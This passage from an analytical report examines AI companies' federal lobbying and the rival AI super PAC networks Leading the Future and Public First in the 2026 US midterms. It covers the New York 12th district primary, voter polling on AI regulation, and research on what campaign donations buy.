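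The government can use funding to influence what a company does. Congress barred companies that took the factory grants from greatly expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. The Trump administration went much further in August 2025, when it used unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel to cover part of the price of a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Congress had set the conditions on the grants, but it had not asked for shares or planned for the money to be used to buy them.

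Public computing would let Congress influence who gets chips without the fight it had over GAIN. The government would buy the chips and choose which researchers could use them, so Nvidia would gain a customer instead of losing one. But appropriators would have to fund the program every year, whereas GAIN would have cost taxpayers very little.

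## Lobbying, campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Nvidia spent $1.25 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, shortly before the House moved to amend its defense bill to include chip controls that the company opposed. Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls, spent $1.97 million. AI industry executives and investors put much larger sums into that year's elections, where two opposing networks tried to determine who would write AI laws.

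### What the companies spent on lobbying

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives the second-quarter figures for four of the companies below. The Google figure is half of the six-month total in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
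| Google | about $3.3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than doubled in a year and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while Google's hardly changed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million. Meta spent about $13 million, an estimate based on its second-quarter figure and the 15% drop from the first quarter. It spent another $5.9 million from July to September, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

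OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, in which the government watchdog POGO reviewed the disclosures. POGO reports a 23% increase over the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million then, but the table's second-quarter figures for the three companies total only $4.42 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported. That would count some money twice, because a company's own total should already include those fees, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. If POGO is right about the growth, the three companies' own third-quarter filings would total about $5.4 million.

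The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby to report each quarter roughly what they spent contacting federal officials and preparing to do so, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and whether they approached the House, the Senate or an agency. They do not have to name the members they met or say whether they supported a bill. The totals leave out campaign donations, most public advertising and lobbying of state governments. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying does not have to register, so a chief executive can meet a dozen senators without being listed as a lobbyist.

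The totals also cover far more than AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement, and Meta also lobbies to protect its social networks. Nobody can work out from the filings how much a company spent on a single bill such as the FRONTIER Act.

### Two networks with different aims

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks, launched in August 2025. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026)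 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Other backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity.

Two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. The network consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and several PACs. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit does not publish its donors, but Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026).

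Anthropic says that neither gift can be used to influence an election, but a gift for one purpose can free other money for another, which weakens the restriction. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $50 million on public education and $10 million on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, it can still spend $50 million on education and raise its election budget to $30 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns.

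Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Anthropic's February statement lists what it expected Public First to support:

- transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models
- a federal framework, with no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks.

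By July the company also wanted governments to be able to slow or block a dangerous model.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) quotes Carson calling preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress adopts a comprehensive approach. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied opposing state laws and pointed to his group's support for New York's RAISE Act, though that support came only after Governor Hochul had weakened the act.

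Brockman's position is harder to explain. In November he and Sam Altman called for limits on how capable AI may become, while he was one of the main funders of a network that campaigns for light regulation. He might see no contradiction if Congress set the limits nationally, or his views may have changed since the network began. A company's public proposals don't fully show which political causes its leaders fund.

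### How the networks choose candidates

Both networks back Republicans and Democrats, and both have mostly chosen people who were likely to win. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. Leading the Future also supported at least one candidate who had proposed regulation, spending about $259,000 on Jay Obernolte, who had helped write the FRONTIER Act but wanted to override some state laws.

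The advertisements often say little about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called House candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". The group spent about $372,000 on the ad, and Gober won the nomination. Liking the ad did not mean endorsing any position on AI, but Gober would know who had paid for it.

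A high win rate is poor evidence of a super PAC's influence, because a group that wants to look powerful can improve its record by backing a few more certain winners. Strategists on both sides had studied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024, and Leading the Future copied its model. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in 2026 the candidates Fairshake backed won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

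### The New York primary

The winner of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is almost certain to win the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. By February it had spent $1.1 million attacking him. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm then put in $450,000 to help him.

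By the vote on June 23, outside groups that favored AI safety rules had spent about $19 million for Bores, and Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of federal campaign records, attributes $21.3 million to Leading the Future and Public First together, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. The rest of the $19 million came from allied groups and donors such as Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor.

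Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme and portrayed him as Anthropic's candidate. Vlasto said Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send him to Congress. Other ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which sold software to immigration authorities, though Palantir's co-founder was funding the network. Bores said he had quit over that work. He told voters that AI donors feared him because he had passed a strong safety law, and described the contest as "one ideology versus another: regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't", according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

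His rivals attacked him over the money on both sides. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. It would be easy to conclude that $8 million of attacks had beaten an author of AI regulation, but there are other good explanations:

- Lasher was the favorite from early on and close to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.
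- Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support him. With that included, the outside money was almost even, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher.
- Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, so voters who wanted AI regulation did not need to choose Bores.

The attacks may have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin's group supports AI safety laws, and Bores also had $19 million in support and eight months of campaigning, so the backlash probably accounts for only part of his rise.

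Lasher said on election night that he would not take his cues from either company. Public First had told reporters before the vote that it would be comfortable with him. "We win either way," Carson said. If so, Public First spent about $13 million to choose between two candidates with similar positions on AI, presumably to show other politicians that it would defend an ally.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks such signals are much of the point. A member who sees a colleague attacked with $8 million of advertising may decide to leave AI alone. There was little sign of this in Congress afterward, and members introduced or drafted stricter bills in the autumn than in the spring. But the members behind those bills may have had safe seats or strong views, and the signal could have frightened off others without leaving any record.

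### November

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, most of it in primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers he interviewed thought the PACs had noticed how unpopular the industry was.

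White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports these results in close races:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: more than $4 million for Darline Graham (R) | She lost. |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | She lost. |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | He lost. |
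| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | He won. |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost. |

Estimates for South Carolina range from White's $4.1 million to Stan's $4.8 million. The winner there, Democrat Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, also supported losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

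Public First did better than Leading the Future in these races, but five are far too few to show that its message was more popular. Most of both networks' losing candidates were Republicans, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. A network that had picked Republicans at random in close races would also have done badly.

Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The change of control hurt the network more than losing any one seat. In July, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had told CNBC that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but from January Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI, said both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing", though he did not rule out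 a federal standard.

### What voters thought about AI

Large majorities of Americans say they want AI regulated. In February Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". A March NBC News poll, cited by Rogelberg, found that 57% of voters believed AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults a more useful question, one that included a tradeoff. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But few people object to "safety" and "data security" in a survey, and respondents did not have to choose a regulator or decide whether to override state laws, the questions that have divided Congress.

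In August 2024, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The survey predates Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, and opinion has probably become more hostile since.

People who want AI regulation do not necessarily base their vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had gained more importance than any other issue, according to Rogelberg, but ranked only 29th. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

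Data centers mattered more. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and Chow concluded that anger over them had helped Democrats. The ballot measures are strong evidence of opposition to data centers, since people were voting on them directly. They don't show that AI decided races for Congress, where voters were also judging Trump, prices and a war. They are also weak evidence of what voters think about frontier models. Someone who votes against a data center to protect the water supply may have no opinion about whether the Commerce Department should license the model that runs in it. That difference may be why the House agreed so easily on data center power costs but not on frontier models.

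### Access and votes

Political scientists have struggled to measure what campaign donations buy, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its local members, all of them campaign donors. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices and told them that the visitors were donors. They told the other 127 only that the visitors were constituents.

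| Who was offered for the meeting | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff, including those above | 5.5% | 18.8% |

The offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, so the word "donors" very likely caused the difference. But the 12.5% is only eight offices and the 2.4% is three. Most offices did not offer anyone senior, even to donors.

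The experiment measured who got a meeting, not what happened afterward. A member might meet a donor and then vote with their party, as they would have anyway. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to make members less likely to vote the donor's way.

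Access can still be valuable even if it doesn't change a vote. Most decisions about AI bills are made before any vote, when an aide chooses a threshold or a chair decides what to leave off the agenda. A company that gets an early meeting can influence those choices, and a study of recorded votes would miss that influence.

The finding also fits frontier developers less well than ordinary donors. Altman and Amodei could already get meetings because members wanted to know what their companies were building. For them, money probably matters more as a threat or reward at election time. Kalla and Broockman did not test this, since their donors were private citizens who did not threaten to spend millions of dollars against members who refused to meet them.

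Recent studies of AI lobbying cover spending more than its results. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It also cited a count of 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Companies have more reason to lobby when more bills threaten them, so a rise in spending alongside few new laws does not prove that the spending stopped the bills. Lobbying can also fail, as Nvidia's did against the chip measures in the latest defense bill.

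### Buying protection or buying inaction

Leading the Future accuses Anthropic of paying for safety campaigns to burden its competitors. Anthropic replied in February that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the most powerful models. Carson said his group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

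The reply is fairly convincing on transparency, because disclosure is a small burden for any large developer. It is weaker on chip exports and the distillation of American models. Anthropic wants Congress to restrict both, and each restriction would directly hurt its Chinese competitors. The restrictions could still be good policy, but Anthropic would gain commercially whether or not they made anyone safer.

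Critics of the industry's spending also charge that it buys inaction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was exaggerating, because Public First's supporters outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race by more than two to one. Vlasto says his group wants Congress to act "now and urgently".

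There is some reason to believe Vlasto, because inaction in Congress leaves the states free to pass laws that his donors dislike. The donors would gain more from a mild federal law that overrode state laws. The Bores campaign suggests that they also cared a good deal about how strict the rules were. Leading the Future accepted the weakened RAISE Act, then spent about $8 million opposing Bores, who had wanted the stronger version.

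If the donors did want inaction, their spending may not have been necessary. Trump opposed regulation, Republican leaders controlled the floor, and members disagreed about state laws. Each of these obstacles would probably have stopped a strong frontier AI bill in 2026 even without super PAC spending. Democratic control of Congress will remove one of them, so the next two years should be a better test of how much legislation donors can block.
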